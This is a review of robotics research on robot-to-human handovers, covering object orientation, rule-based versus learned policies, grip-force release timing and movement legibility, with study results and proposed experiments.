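Chan, Pan and colleagues (2015), in *Characterization of handover orientations used by humans*, found that the way people naturally hand over objects does not always suit the receiver. They concluded that a robot learning from natural handovers may need to distinguish good examples from bad ones. Chan describes the full experiment in *Research on Affordance-Focused Learning and Generalization through Observation of Proper Handovers*. Twenty people, working in pairs, passed each other 20 everyday objects while a motion-capture system recorded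 how they held the objects. At first they had no instructions. In later rounds, the experimenter asked givers to do either what was easiest for themselves or what was most comfortable and convenient for the receiver.

To compare the rounds, Chan gave each object an affordance axis, a line through it that people tend to point in the same direction, such as the line along a hammer's handle. Chan then tested whether the axis's direction changed between rounds by more than it normally varied when givers were thinking of the receiver. For 13 of the 20 objects, natural handovers differed significantly from receiver-centred ones.

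| Object | Average difference between natural and receiver-centred handovers | Normal variation | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 13° | 11° | No |
| Knife | 54° | 42° | No |
| Screwdriver | 59° | 38° | Yes |
| Scissors | 56° | 30° | Yes |
| Hammer | 68° | 37° | Yes |
| Wrench | 66° | 27° | Yes |

Chan suggests that givers turned the knife's tip away without being asked because they could see the danger, and that they did otherwise only when told to suit themselves. Receivers in this study didn't have to use the objects after taking them, so the result hints, but does not show, that people protect others from a knife even when nobody needs the handle. The difference for the knife was almost as large as for the scissors, and it failed to reach significance partly because people varied so much in how they presented the knife, even when they were thinking of the receiver. People also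 didn't naturally take such care with scissors, forks or screwdrivers, which can hurt someone too.

The measure misses which way a mug's handle points, because the mug's affordance axis runs from bottom to top. It registers only that people kept the mug upright. Yet when givers did what suited them, more than half picked the mug up by its handle or rim and did not turn the handle towards the receiver, whereas more than three quarters offered the handle when they thought of the receiver.

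A robot that has watched several people pass the same object must combine what it saw into one orientation. Chan's method picks the orientation $\bar R$ with the smallest total angle to the observed orientations $R_i$:

$$\bar R = \arg\min_R \sum_i d(R, R_i), \qquad d(R, R_i) = \arccos\left(\frac{\mathrm{tr}(R^{-1}R_i) - 1}{2}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the angle the object must turn through to get from one orientation to the other, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of the rotation matrix. Because the formula adds up the angles without squaring them, the result behaves like a median, and a few careless givers hardly affect it. If seven givers point the handle at the receiver (0°) and three point it the opposite way (180°), an ordinary average of the angles would be 54°, which nobody demonstrated, but Chan's method returns 0°.

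The method fails when most of the examples are bad. In Cini and colleagues' study, 84% of givers held the handle when passing a key to someone who was about to put it down. A robot that learned from them would treat holding the handle as the correct way to pass a key.

Chan proposes checking how much the examples vary as a safeguard. Averaged over the 20 objects, orientations varied by 27° when givers were thinking of the receiver, 34° in natural handovers and 38° when givers did what suited them. A wide spread therefore suggests that some of the examples are poor. If the examples of an object vary too much, Chan's robot system copies one of them instead of combining them, which is risky with a knife because that example may be a poor one. The check also misses bad habits that nearly everyone shares, because these produce a narrow spread.

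Once a robot has good examples, it can apply them to new objects. Chan's system groups objects by how people move and use them, because objects that look alike, such as a plate and a flying disc, can have different purposes. It classed an unfamiliar cutter with kitchen knives, and the robot offered the handle with the tip pointing away from the receiver.

Researchers can also ask receivers how they prefer to be handed an object. *Studying How Object Handoff Orientations Relate to Subject Preferences on Handover* describes recordings of 96 pairings among 32 people, covering 204 objects. After each handover, participants rated their comfort and whether they agreed with its location. The receiver then showed how they would have preferred to receive the object, so the researchers could compare the ratings with how closely the actual orientation matched the preferred one. They expected givers'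 and receivers' preferences to differ at times, whereas earlier studies had often assumed that everyone shared the same attitudes. Each person took part in six pairings on average, which makes it easier to separate one giver's habits from what people generally do with an object. The public *HOH* dataset (Wiederhold, Megyeri and colleagues, 2023) includes comfort ratings from both givers and receivers for 136 objects.

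With such data, a robot could learn from the receiver's correction instead of the giver's habit, without anyone writing a rule about handles. But a comfort rating is a poor measure of danger. Someone who takes a knife by its handle may find the handover comfortable even if the blade sweeps past a child.

### A simple rule against learned orientations

Lehotský, Christensen and Chrysostomou (2023), in *Optimizing Robot-to-Human Object Handovers using Vision-based Affordance Information*, compared learning from people with writing the convention down. Their robot at Aalborg University used a vision system that labels the parts of an object by what they are for, such as grasping, cutting or containing. It then applied one of two rules:

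- If the object has a separate handle, hold another part and point the handle at the receiver.
- If it is a cup, mug, bowl or bottle, keep it upright.

The second rule prevents the upside-down mugs that two of the language-model systems offered.

For the learned alternative, eight people handed 12 objects to one of the researchers, who calculated an average orientation for each object. The learned orientations agreed with the rules, which is less surprising given that the researchers had told the givers to think of the receiver's comfort. As in Chan's receiver-centred round, this instruction kept much of the givers' carelessness out of the robot's data.

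Six people then took a cup, a bowl, a mallet, a spoon and a spatula from the robot, once with each method and once with random orientations. They rated the handovers from 1 (best) to 5 (worst):

| Question | Rule | Learned | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| Comfortable to grasp | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Natural orientation | 1.83 | 1.83 | 3.17 |
| Appropriate orientation | 1.83 | 1.83 | 3.50 |

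Four of the six participants preferred the rule, two preferred the learned orientations and nobody preferred the random ones. With so few people, the table shows little more than that both methods beat chance on orientation. Oddly, people felt less safe with the learned orientations than with random ones. Lehotský and colleagues suspect that the path the arm took to reach the learned orientations influenced people's preference for the rule, and that path may also have affected how safe they felt.

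The rule did better in a separate test of the whole system, where the objects included a knife. In 60 attempts with each method, the robot delivered the object in the correct orientation 45 times with the rule and 30 times with the learned orientations. It failed to find a path for its arm in 15% of attempts with the learned orientations, and never with the rule. A learned average specifies one exact orientation, while the rule only requires the handle to point at the receiver, so the robot can roll a spatula around its long axis until it finds a position its arm can reach.

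A looser instruction can therefore work better than a faithful copy. Both methods offered the same end, so the comparison doesn't show that the rule reflects human conventions better. The researchers cite Cini and colleagues in support of their handle rule, so that rule also draws partly on recordings of people.

### Learning from people who are using things

A robot avoids the problem of careless givers if it learns from people using objects instead of handing them over. In *ContactHandover*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on records of where 50 people touched each of 27 household objects while using it, so that the network could predict which parts of an object a person will want to hold. People agree closely on where to hold many tools. In data that Scheidemann and colleagues analysed, two people's grips on a knife typically differed by 10 millimetres, compared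 with 40 for a wine glass.

The robot then scores each possible grasp $g$ as

$$C(g) = \lambda S(g) - (1-\lambda)\,O(g)$$

where $S(g)$ is its confidence that the grasp will hold, $O(g)$ is the share of the predicted contact area that the gripper would cover, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Suppose a grasp on a hammer's handle has a confidence of 0.9 but covers 60% of the contact area, while one on the head has a confidence of 0.6 and covers 5%. The handle scores 0.15 and the head 0.28, so the robot takes the head. It turns the object to bring the contact area as close as possible to the receiver's eyes, on the assumption that people want to see what they are about to hold.

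In simulation, 68.5% of handovers succeeded, meaning the receiver could both see and reach more than half of the area people normally touch. The rate fell to 63.0% without the scoring step, and to 51.1% when the robot kept the scoring but chose a random orientation. Turning the object the right way therefore mattered more than gripping it in the right place. The test objects came from the same collection as the training data, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the robot would hand over unfamiliar tools.

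This approach avoids learning from tidying up, because people using a screwdriver all hold the handle. But it also leaves the data with no information about danger. The score is calculated the same way for a hammer and an axe, and the robot points the axe's blade away from the receiver only because the handle is at the other end. If a tool had a blade beside its handle, the robot could bring both towards the receiver's face.

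### Why the handle-first rule later came last

*R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods on 16 objects in the same simulation. A handle-first rule came last, succeeding in 64.8% of attempts with objects that people can take in many ways, such as bowls, and 39.0% with objects that have a particular part for the receiver, such as screwdrivers and drills.

This seems to contradict the Aalborg result, especially as the rule is the same one. Zhang and colleagues credit it to Lehotský and colleagues' paper and kept its way of orienting objects, though they changed the meeting point from midway between the two parties to a position opposite the receiver's palm. The breakdown of failures with the more demanding objects explains most of the conflict:

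| Outcome | Handle-first rule | FC-Handover | ContactHandover | Intent-Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 39.0% | 48.8% | 55.4% | 66.0% |
| No workable path for the arm | 29.0% | 23.0% | 19.6% | 14.8% |
| Robot touched the hand | 12.6% | 7.8% | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| Object not close enough to the hand | 9.2% | 4.6% | 8.4% | 4.0% |
| Gripper covered the receiver's part | 6.2% | 9.2% | 4.2% | 3.8% |
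| Object too wide for the gripper | 4.0% | 6.6% | 7.4% | 4.2% |

With the handle-first rule, the gripper covered the part the receiver needed in only 6 attempts out of 100. In about 42, the arm could not reach the required position or touched the person's hand. The benchmark counts only the first failure in each attempt, so the 6 may not include every covered handle. With the rule, the robot chose the correct end to offer, but the rule did not help it find a safe way to offer that end.

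The Aalborg team had attributed the rule's success to the freedom it left the robot. The benchmark required each method to supply one exact position, and Zhang and colleagues describe the rule as a fixed orientation that doesn't account for the arm's reach or collisions, so they appear to have tested it without that freedom. They also compared it with stronger methods. The Aalborg team had used random orientations and a simple average for comparison, whereas the benchmark's winner, Intent-Handover, generates possible positions of the hand and object from a written instruction, then selects a safe grasp that leaves the right part free.

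Intent-Handover also shows how recordings can be combined with written conventions. Zhang and colleagues took recordings of people and labelled them with instructions, such as giving the screwdriver's handle to the human, so the data for methods of this kind include a convention already put into words.

### Measured safety and felt safety

Thirty people then received objects from a real robot, in 600 trials. The handle-first rule came third with a 60.0% success rate, behind Intent-Handover (73.3%) and FC-Handover (63.3%) and ahead of ContactHandover (56.7%). The rule improved more than any other method from simulation to the real trials. The simulated hand had stayed still, and the researchers think people helped by turning their wrists. People noticed the effort, however, and rated the rule only 2.5 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for Intent-Handover.

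Participants' safety ratings did not match the contact rates measured in simulation. ContactHandover touched the receiver's hand in 3.6% of simulated attempts on average, less often than any other method, but people rated it the least safe of the four, at 2.4 out of 5. Intent-Handover touched the hand in 6.3% of simulated attempts and scored 3.7. Zhang and colleagues explain that errors in the real robot's sensors led ContactHandover to cover the part people wanted to hold, so people had to reach awkwardly and the object sometimes slipped.

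Part of the gap comes from comparing a simulation that had no sensor errors with a real robot that had many. The simulated measure also counts only contact between the hand and the robot's arm or gripper, not where the object's sharp end points, so a robot could score perfectly while pointing a knife at the receiver's stomach. The ratings are no better as a measure of danger, because people may feel safe when a robot presents the handle smoothly even if they are in the path of the blade. Developers would have to record the blade's direction throughout the handover to know whether a robot has learned the convention about blades.

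### Two hands for a senior

Which end to offer, and with how many hands, can also depend on who the receiver is. In some cultures, people show respect to an elder or a customer by using both hands to give them something. Chan notes that the same formality can seem unfriendly towards an equal, so a robot cannot rely on formal handovers for everyone.

Chan tested whether a robot could learn such a convention, using the hierarchy of a university laboratory. An experimenter playing a master's student handed a mug to the robot, which took the part of a doctoral student, another master's student or an undergraduate:

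| Receiver's status | How the experimenter gave the mug |
|---|---|
| Senior | With both hands, handle towards the receiver |
| Equal | With one hand, handle towards the receiver |
| Junior | With one hand, holding the handle |

After five demonstrations of each version, the robot played the master's student and passed the mug to people in the three roles, choosing correctly each time. One person staged all the demonstrations, so the experiment shows that a robot can store a convention about status, but not how widely people follow it or whether they mind when a robot gets it wrong.

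When handing the junior a mug, the giver keeps the handle. A robot that had learned this pattern would present the hot side of a mug of fresh coffee to the person of lowest status. The demonstrations do not show that safety should take priority over courtesy when the two conflict.

Chan's robot could select the right version because the experimenter had assigned a status to everyone involved. Video rarely shows who is senior to whom, and a large collection from many countries would mix one-handed and two-handed giving. A cloned policy might then use both hands with a child and one with a grandparent. Engineers could write a rule for each culture, but they would have to decide which one applies in a household whose members grew up with different customs. A language model may have learned the customs from its training text, but it would also need information about who is in the room. A robot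 with one arm could not follow the two-handed version and would need another way to show respect.

### An experiment that could separate the reasons

Nobody in these studies has clearly tested whether people protect a receiver from a sharp end when the receiver has no use for the handle. Cini and colleagues varied what the receiver would do next but included no knife. Chan included a knife and gave receivers nothing to do with it, but had no harmless object of the same shape for comparison. An experiment that combined the two designs would use a sharp knife and a blunt replica, and receivers who either chop something or put the knife in the sink:

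| Knife | Receiver will chop vegetables | Receiver will put it in the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Ease of use and caution both favour the handle | Only caution favours the handle |
| Blunt replica | Only ease of use favours the handle | Neither reason favours the handle |

The key comparison is between the sharp knife and the replica when both are on their way to the sink. Suppose people offer the replica's handle 39% of the time, as they did with the screwdriver that receivers were going to put down. If caution raises the figure to 78% for the sharp knife, about 24 givers with each knife (counting people, not handovers) would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If caution adds only 20 percentage points, the researchers would need about 97 givers with each.

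The study's design would affect the answer. Receivers should be free to adjust their grip, as they are at home. Givers should not know that the study is about knives, since people who feel watched may take more care. The researchers would also need objects other than knives, such as chisels, scissors and skewers. Ortenzi and colleagues similarly say in their review that studies of orientation need a wider range of objects than studies of how people reach.

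A harder version would use a task in which convenience and safety favor different ends. For example, if the receiver is going to put a steak knife into a dishwasher basket handle down, the blade is more convenient to take. A giver who cares only about being helpful would offer the blade, while one who is thinking about cuts would still offer the handle.

If people turn the sharp knife around much more often than the replica, a robot could learn the safety convention from ordinary recordings of washing-up. If they treat the two knives alike, the recordings can teach a robot to present handles helpfully, but engineers will need another source for the rule about blades.

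## Do recordings show when to let go?

Recordings can teach a robot when to let go, but only if they include touch data. Video shows which end of a tool the giver offers and when the receiver's hand closes on it, but not whether that hand is bearing any weight. In the most direct test so far, a robot whose policy used no touch data let go of a box for nine out of ten people when they took hold of it without pulling.

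### How people let go

Each person squeezes the object with a grip force and supports part of its weight with a load force. Medina, Duvallet and colleagues, in *A Human-Inspired Controller for Fluid Human-Robot Handovers*, measured grip with pressure sensors on a glove that one person wore, and load with a force sensor joining the object's two handles. In 25 handovers involving three people, the giver's grip weakened almost in a straight line as the receiver took over the weight. Wesley Chan and colleagues had earlier found the same relation. They had also noticed that givers keep a light grip for a moment after the receiver has taken the whole load, which protects the object if the receiver's hold turns out to be poor. A simple version of the pattern is

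$$G \approx G_0 + k\alpha$$

where $G$ is the giver's grip force, $\alpha$ is the share of the weight that the giver still carries (1 at the start, 0 at the end), $k$ is the rate at which grip rises with load, and $G_0$ is the safety margin. With a margin of 2 newtons and a $k$ of 8, a giver squeezes a bottle with 10 newtons while carrying all of it and with 6 newtons once the receiver has taken half. If the receiver then loses hold, the giver's share of the weight goes back up and so does the grip. A gripper that springs open at a threshold cannot recover in this way.

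Mason and MacKenzie (2005), in *Grip forces when passing an object to a partner*, found that the exchange took about half a second on average, and that the giver's grip fell at much the same rate as the receiver's rose. Givers rely on sight as well as touch. Controzzi, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Humans adjust their grip force when passing an object*, found that givers start to release just as the receiver makes contact, however fast the receiver's hand is moving, because they watch it approach. When Döhring, Müller and Joch (2020), in *Grip-force modulation in human-to-human object handovers*, blindfolded the givers, the release began 50 milliseconds later. A thick wool glove delayed it by only 22 milliseconds. Video therefore captures part of the timing, because it shows the receiver's approach, but it doesn't record the forces a giver uses to judge whether to keep letting go.

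Few experiments have measured these forces. Kopnarski and colleagues found only four studies of human pairs that recorded grip force. Khanna, Björkman and Smith (2023), in *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications*, recorded 8,672 handovers by 13 pairs, who passed a baton fitted with force sensors back and forth across a table. The baton normally weighed 0.8 kilograms. In some rounds the researchers added a kilogram, and in others the giver closed their eyes while letting go. The averages across the pairs were:

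| Condition | From the receiver's touch to full release | Time the giver took to loosen their grip |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 483 ms | 459 ms |
| 1 kg heavier | 560 ms | 546 ms |
| Giver's eyes closed | 579 ms | 542 ms |

Givers in all 13 pairs took longer to loosen their grip on the heavier baton, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 pairs. Receivers also pulled harder on the heavier baton, though not in proportion to its weight. Any robot that waits for one fixed amount of pull before letting go will therefore work better with some objects than others.

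### Rules that wait for a pull

*Impact of Object Weight in Handovers* (Khanna, Björkman and Smith, 2025) reports that a pull is the most common signal for a robot to let go. A sensor in the robot's wrist measures the force along the direction of the handover, and the gripper opens when the force passes a threshold.

In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) set a robot to let go of an object when a person pulled with at least 3 newtons, roughly the force needed to lift 300 grams. They tested this threshold with 68 people who had never physically interacted with the robot. The robot held out an object and asked the person to take it back. Some people pulled and had the object within three seconds. Others held it lightly at first and pulled harder when nothing happened. A third group held on but didn't pull hard enough, and some of them told the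 robot to let go. For this group, the gripper opened automatically ten seconds after the robot's request.

Over repeated handovers, 48 of the 68 people also changed how they took the object, and 27 of them switched between pulling and just holding. A designer therefore could not solve the problem by measuring each user's habits once.

Lowering the threshold causes the opposite problem. In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, Li, Shao and Hsu (2026) tested two threshold rules with 12 people and 30 household objects. They blindfolded the participants so they couldn't compensate for the robot's mistakes by watching it. Experts who did not know which rule the robot was following judged from video whether the person had a firm hold when the robot let go.

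One rule opened the gripper at any force above 1 newton, in any direction. It often let go as soon as a hand brushed the object, and only 67.5% of handovers succeeded. The other rule waited until the person was supporting 80% of the object's weight, or pushing up with at least half a newton if the object was very light. It succeeded 65.0% of the time, and could release heavy objects too late and light ones too early. The person had to lift a 1-kilogram bottle with almost 8 newtons, and some people who held a heavy object firmly without lifting eventually gave up. A toothbrush needed only half a newton, which an accidental nudge from below can easily reach.

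### Testing the receiver's hold

Both rules failed because different kinds of contact can produce the same force. A hand resting under a bottle and a hand wrapped around it may push up equally hard. Li and colleagues therefore had the robot test the hold by moving the object slightly up and down, by no more than 2 centimetres, and measuring how the person's hand resisted. They modelled the resistance as

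$$f = \begin{cases} w_{\text{up}}\,u & \text{if } u \ge 0 \\ w_{\text{down}}\,u & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $u$ is the speed at which the robot tries to move the object upwards, $f$ is the vertical force from the person's hand, and the two values of $w$ describe how strongly the hand resists upward and downward movement. The robot estimates both values of $w$, and its uncertainty about them, from the last second of measurements. It then chooses the small movement that should reduce that uncertainty most.

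The robot lets go when it estimates with 99% confidence that the person's hand can support half the object's weight, push up with half a newton and pull down with half a newton. A hand underneath a bottle cannot pull it down, so the robot keeps hold. This method succeeded in 117 of 120 handovers (97.5%).

The result is good evidence that engineers should write conventions down, because the method used no recordings of human handovers. Waiting for a pull relies on a common sign that the receiver is ready. Li and colleagues instead wrote down what the giver needs to know, which is whether the receiver can hold the object and keep it steady. Their rule can fail under a strong sideways push, works only with rigid objects, and would presumably make someone who takes a bowl on an open palm wait a long time. Some participants found the robot too slow to let go. Participants rated it 63.5 out of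 100 on a standard usability scale, slightly below the 67.9 for the 1-newton rule, which released almost a third of the objects too early.

### A release learned from people's forces

Khanna's team at KTH used their recordings to test the rival view that demonstrations already contain the right moment to let go. They trained a neural network on the forces and torques between the two people. The network uses the last 0.83 seconds of these measurements to predict whether a human giver would have begun to let go.

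Twenty people then took objects from a robot that used this network, a rule based on the share of the weight, or a rule based on pull. With the baton from the recordings, the network released faster than either rule, and 95% of the participants ranked its release the most natural. Nobody had given the network a definition of a firm hold, so the recordings must have contained useful information about timing.

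Khanna and colleagues later acknowledged that the advantage did not carry over to much lighter or heavier objects, for which the learned release was neither the fastest nor the one people found most natural. A likely reason is that the network learned force values specific to a 0.8-kilogram baton. Half the weight of that baton is about 4 newtons, while a 200-gram mug weighs only 2 newtons. Human givers seem to respond to the share of the weight the receiver has taken, which works for both objects.

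The team responded by recording another 3,235 handovers with five more weights, from 1.0 to 2.0 kilograms, and developed a release method that adapts to the object's weight. They report that it outperformed the methods they compared it with. The remedy combined more varied data with the researchers' decision that the robot should account for weight.

Another of the team's networks predicts how a human giver's grip will weaken, so that a robot could loosen its fingers gradually. *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* (Khanna, Björkman and Smith, 2023) reports that the network's predictions were close to the real forces for two pairs whose recordings it had not trained on, though the team had not yet tried it on a robot. Gradual release seems worth copying. Medina and colleagues found that the robot and the person strained against each other less with gradual release than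 with a gripper that opened at a threshold, although one person did all eight handovers.

For all the KTH force recordings, the researchers told people which end of the baton to hold and to grip it with their fingertips, so that the sensors could measure the force. The recordings therefore contain hardly any of the clumsy or accidental contact that a robot in a kitchen would have to recognise.

### Is caution visible in recordings?

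If people let go more carefully when an object could hurt someone, and recordings capture this, a robot could learn the same caution without a list of dangerous objects.

Morissette, Baghi and colleagues (2023) made a first attempt to answer this question in *A Study of Human-Robot Handover through Human-Human Object Transfer*. People passed each other a paper cup that was either empty or filled to the brim with water. The handover took longer with the full cup, and so did the part when both people were touching it. In a second experiment, the giver held a soft touch sensor between two fingers, and a camera inside the sensor recorded how its surface deformed. The deformation peaked around the moment of release with both cups, but the peak was narrower and more sudden with the full one, which the researchers interpret as a sign of more careful handling.

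The study was preliminary, and the full cup was also heavier. Khanna's recordings show that weight alone slows people's release, but weight probably doesn't explain the whole difference. An extra kilogram delayed release by 87 milliseconds, so a quarter of a litre of water would add only about 20 milliseconds if the effect is proportional. The researchers timed the handovers by watching video, and 20 milliseconds is less than the gap between two ordinary video frames.

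A fairer comparison would use two objects of the same weight. The newer KTH recordings include such a comparison, in which people passed a 2.06-kilogram pitcher 69 times with water in it and 91 times with solid weights. These recordings capture only movement, so they could show whether people carry water more carefully but not whether they grip the pitcher for longer. People do seem to carry water more carefully. Khanna and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were already moving more carefully as they reached for a full cup, and software could detect this before the handover ended.

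A robot could therefore learn from video to slow down with a full cup. But spilled water only makes a mess, and nobody in these studies passed anything that could burn or cut the receiver.

### A robot that had to ignore false pulls

The most complete test of learned release uses ergoCub, a humanoid robot at the Italian Institute of Technology. In *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover*, Marra, Berti and colleagues (2026) trained the robot to hold a box in both hands and give it to a person. They fine-tuned GR00T N1.5, a three-billion-parameter VLA from NVIDIA, on their own demonstrations.

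Eight people took the box from the robot while a teleoperator controlled it. Each person did this 25 times with compliance, meaning that the robot's arms yielded to a pull, and 25 times without. Only a fifth of the demonstrations were ordinary handovers. In the others, people first did things that should not make a giver let go:

- they moved their hands close to the box without touching it
- they took hold of it and pushed or pulled in the wrong direction
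- they touched it on and off, with forces in arbitrary directions

Every demonstration ended with a genuine pull, after which the teleoperator opened the robot's hands.

Sensors in eight of the robot's fingertips measured force in three directions. In a preliminary test on recordings full of shakes and taps, a policy that received only the current forces predicted 51 times in ten episodes that the hands should open, while one that received a summary of the last 0.9 seconds did so three times. The researchers used this summary in the main experiment.

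They then compared three policies: one with touch history and compliance, one with touch history but stiff arms, and one with compliance but no touch. Ten new participants did ten trials with each policy, 300 in total. In half of the trials, the robot was supposed to let go. In the other half, it had to hold on for 30 seconds while the person grasped the box without pulling, tapped it, tugged it briefly or pushed it the wrong way.

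| Measure | Touch history and compliance | Touch history only | Compliance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released or held on correctly | 93% | 82% | 54% |
| Median delay from pull to release | 1.70 s | 2.00 s | 2.35 s |
| Highest pull before release | 4.07 N | 4.74 N | 4.67 N |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 6.2 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The full system learned more than a force threshold. In one trial, a participant gave the box two brief tugs of up to 3.8 newtons, and the robot held on. It let go when the same person pulled equally hard for about a second and a half. A robot using a 3-newton threshold would have released the box at the first tug. The full system was least reliable with short, sharp pulls, correctly holding on in only 60% of those trials.

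Compliant arms helped with the physical exchange. When the arms were stiff, people sometimes pulled the box away before the robot's hands had opened, and the box fell in 4% of trials.

### Why the policy without touch let go

The policy without touch correctly held on in only 10% of the trials in which people grasped the box without pulling. It had trained on the same demonstrations as the full system, including all the false pulls, but its input lacked the signal that distinguished a false pull from a real one. The robot's fingertips still measured the forces, and its arms yielded to them, but the policy received only the camera image and the robot's joint positions.

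A person resting their hands on a box looks much like a person about to take it on camera. In the demonstrations, the teleoperator sometimes held on when a person's hands were on the box and sometimes let go. A cloned policy that cannot tell the two cases apart will therefore sometimes let go in both. Compliance made them harder to distinguish, because the arms gave way a little under the weight of the person's hands and the policy could respond as if the person were trying to take the box.

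Even a small chance of letting go at each decision can make an early release likely. The policy chose new actions every 0.8 seconds, or about 37 times during the 30 seconds it had to hold on. If it had a 6% chance of opening the hands each time, independently of the other times, it would hold on to the end in only 10% of trials.

More demonstrations of the same kind would not have helped, because the two situations would still have looked alike. A robot would still need to feel whether the receiver had hold of the box, even if it had correctly inferred that givers wait so as not to drop things or had advice from a language model.

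The successful policy supports learning from demonstrations, but the demonstrations contained false pulls because the researchers knew these would confuse the robot and asked people to perform them. Recordings of people passing boxes at work would contain few tugs that the giver should ignore. The later participants also disturbed the robot in much the same ways as the demonstrators had. The experiment shows that a policy with touch can learn to tell a request from an accident when people have staged enough accidents, but not that it would recognise a kind of accident nobody had thought of.

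### A delay that nobody meant to teach

The demonstrations may also have taught the robot to be slow to let go. Participants said aloud when they began the genuine pull, and the teleoperator opened the robot's hands about a second later. The researchers wanted this pause to give people time to take the weight and the sensors time to record the change in force, not to match what receivers prefer.

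The trained policy's median delay was 1.70 seconds, more than three times as long as Khanna's pairs needed for the whole exchange. Much of this delay probably came from the teleoperator, although the researchers did not test the connection. In the training data, the median delay between the start of the pull and the release was 1.20 seconds. The policy also carried out eight actions between sensor readings, which would have delayed its response to a pull by another 0.4 seconds on average. Together these delays come to 1.6 seconds.

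Some of the waiting was useful. A real pull and a brief tug feel the same for the first fifth of a second, so a robot that tells them apart by duration has to wait. But the demonstrations didn't show how much of the pause was necessary. The researchers also used the training data to set the limit for a prompt release, which was 2.8 seconds. The policy met that limit in 92% of attempts, but a person who took 2.8 seconds to let go would seem reluctant to hand over the box.

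People seem to prefer a faster release. Leusmann, Felder and colleagues cite a preferred reaction time of 429 to 626 milliseconds for people receiving an object from a robot in *Understanding Preferred Robot Reaction Times for Human-Robot Handovers*. This is close to the timing of human pairs and to the 0.4 to 0.6 seconds that Kupcsik and colleagues' participants liked when standing still.

Leusmann and colleagues' own experiment gave a much longer time, because the robot was receiving objects instead of handing them over. Twenty people handed bottles to a robot arm that started to move after one of five delays, averaging between 2.4 and 6.0 seconds from a start sound. Judging by their ratings, the ideal delay was 3.38 seconds. That figure includes the time people took to react and pick up the bottle, so it doesn't mean they would tolerate a robot holding on for three seconds. It does show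 that a robot can move too early as well as too late, and that no single delay suits every part of a handover.

The ergoCub participants were satisfied with a delay of 1.70 seconds, but they had only slower policies to compare it with, and they were taking a box in both hands. Even if that pause feels considerate with a box, it might lead someone to tug at a knife. Robots may also pause on purpose to draw attention to a signal such as a glance, so people could mistake a copied delay for a deliberate one.

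### Experiments that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether people's caution shows in how they let go by repeating the comparison of the two pitchers with force sensors in the handles. The pitchers would weigh the same, so any difference in the release would come from their contents. In the KTH recordings, the release times of a single pair typically had a standard deviation of about 150 milliseconds. With that much variation, researchers would need about 140 handovers of each pitcher per pair to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50-millisecond difference at the usual 5% significance level. This is practical, since pairs passed the 2-kilogram baton about 130 times in nine minutes. Researchers could then put hot water in an insulated pitcher with an open top to test whether people are more careful about burns than about spills.

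A second experiment could train one policy on staged false pulls, as Marra and colleagues did, and another on the same number of ordinary handovers recorded with the same touch sensors. It would then test both on disturbances found in neither training set, such as a child leaning on the box or a sleeve catching on its corner. If the two policies did equally well, staging would be unnecessary. If only the policy trained on staged pulls held on, developers would have to anticipate false signals, much as people who write safety rules have to anticipate hazards.

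The copied delay would be the easiest to test. Two teleoperators could give the same demonstrations, except that one would open the robot's hands 0.3 seconds after the spoken cue and the other after a full second. If the trained policies' delays varied as much as those in the ergoCub demonstrations, about 18 releases with each policy would probably be enough to detect a difference of 0.7 seconds. A difference of that size would show that the policies had copied the teleoperators' delays.

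## Does copying people make a robot's intentions readable?

Before taking an object from a robot, a person has to recognize that the robot is offering it. Two people often agree on a handover through looks and posture before either hand moves, but a robot has fewer ways to show what it is about to do. Copying people gives it readable movements only if the people in the recordings were trying to be understood. If they were only trying to finish the task, the robot learns efficient movements, which can leave an observer unsure what it intends.

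### Legible and predictable movements

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two qualities of movement that can conflict. A movement is legible if an observer who doesn't know its goal can infer it quickly and confidently. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares this to handwriting. Friends would expect a diary to be in its owner's usual scrawl, but the scrawl may be hard to read.

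Their model assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently, so every path has a cost $C$, such as its length. When the robot has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, the observer gives each possible goal $G$ the probability

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{e^{-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}\,P(G)$$

Here $\xi_{S\to Q}$ is the path so far, $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost of reaching $G$ from $Q$, $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. This leaves $V_G(S) - V_G(Q)$, the progress the robot has made towards each goal.

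If the observer gives the true goal a probability of $p(t)$ at time $t$, and the movement lasts until time $T$, the path's legibility $L$ is the weighted average of that probability:

$$L = \frac{\int_0^T f(t)\,p(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ is larger early in the movement and can be the time remaining, $T - t$. Predictability depends only on cost, so the most predictable path is the one with the lowest cost.

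### Two receivers side by side

Suppose two people are each holding out a hand, and the robot has a screwdriver for the person on the right. The hands are 40 centimetres apart and 60 centimetres in front of the gripper, which starts midway between them. If cost is distance in units of 10 centimetres and both people seem equally likely at first, the formula reduces to

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d_{\text{left}} - d_{\text{right}})}}$$

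where the two values of $d$ are the distances from the gripper to each hand.

On the straight path, when the gripper has come 20 centimetres forward, it is 42 centimetres from the right hand and 48 from the left. The difference is 0.59 units, so the observer is 64% sure. On a second path, the gripper moves diagonally until it is directly opposite the right hand, and then goes straight ahead. When it has come 20 centimetres forward, it is 40 centimetres from the right hand and 57 from the left, and the observer is 84% sure.

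| Distance the gripper has come forward | Straight path | Path that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 56% | 68% |
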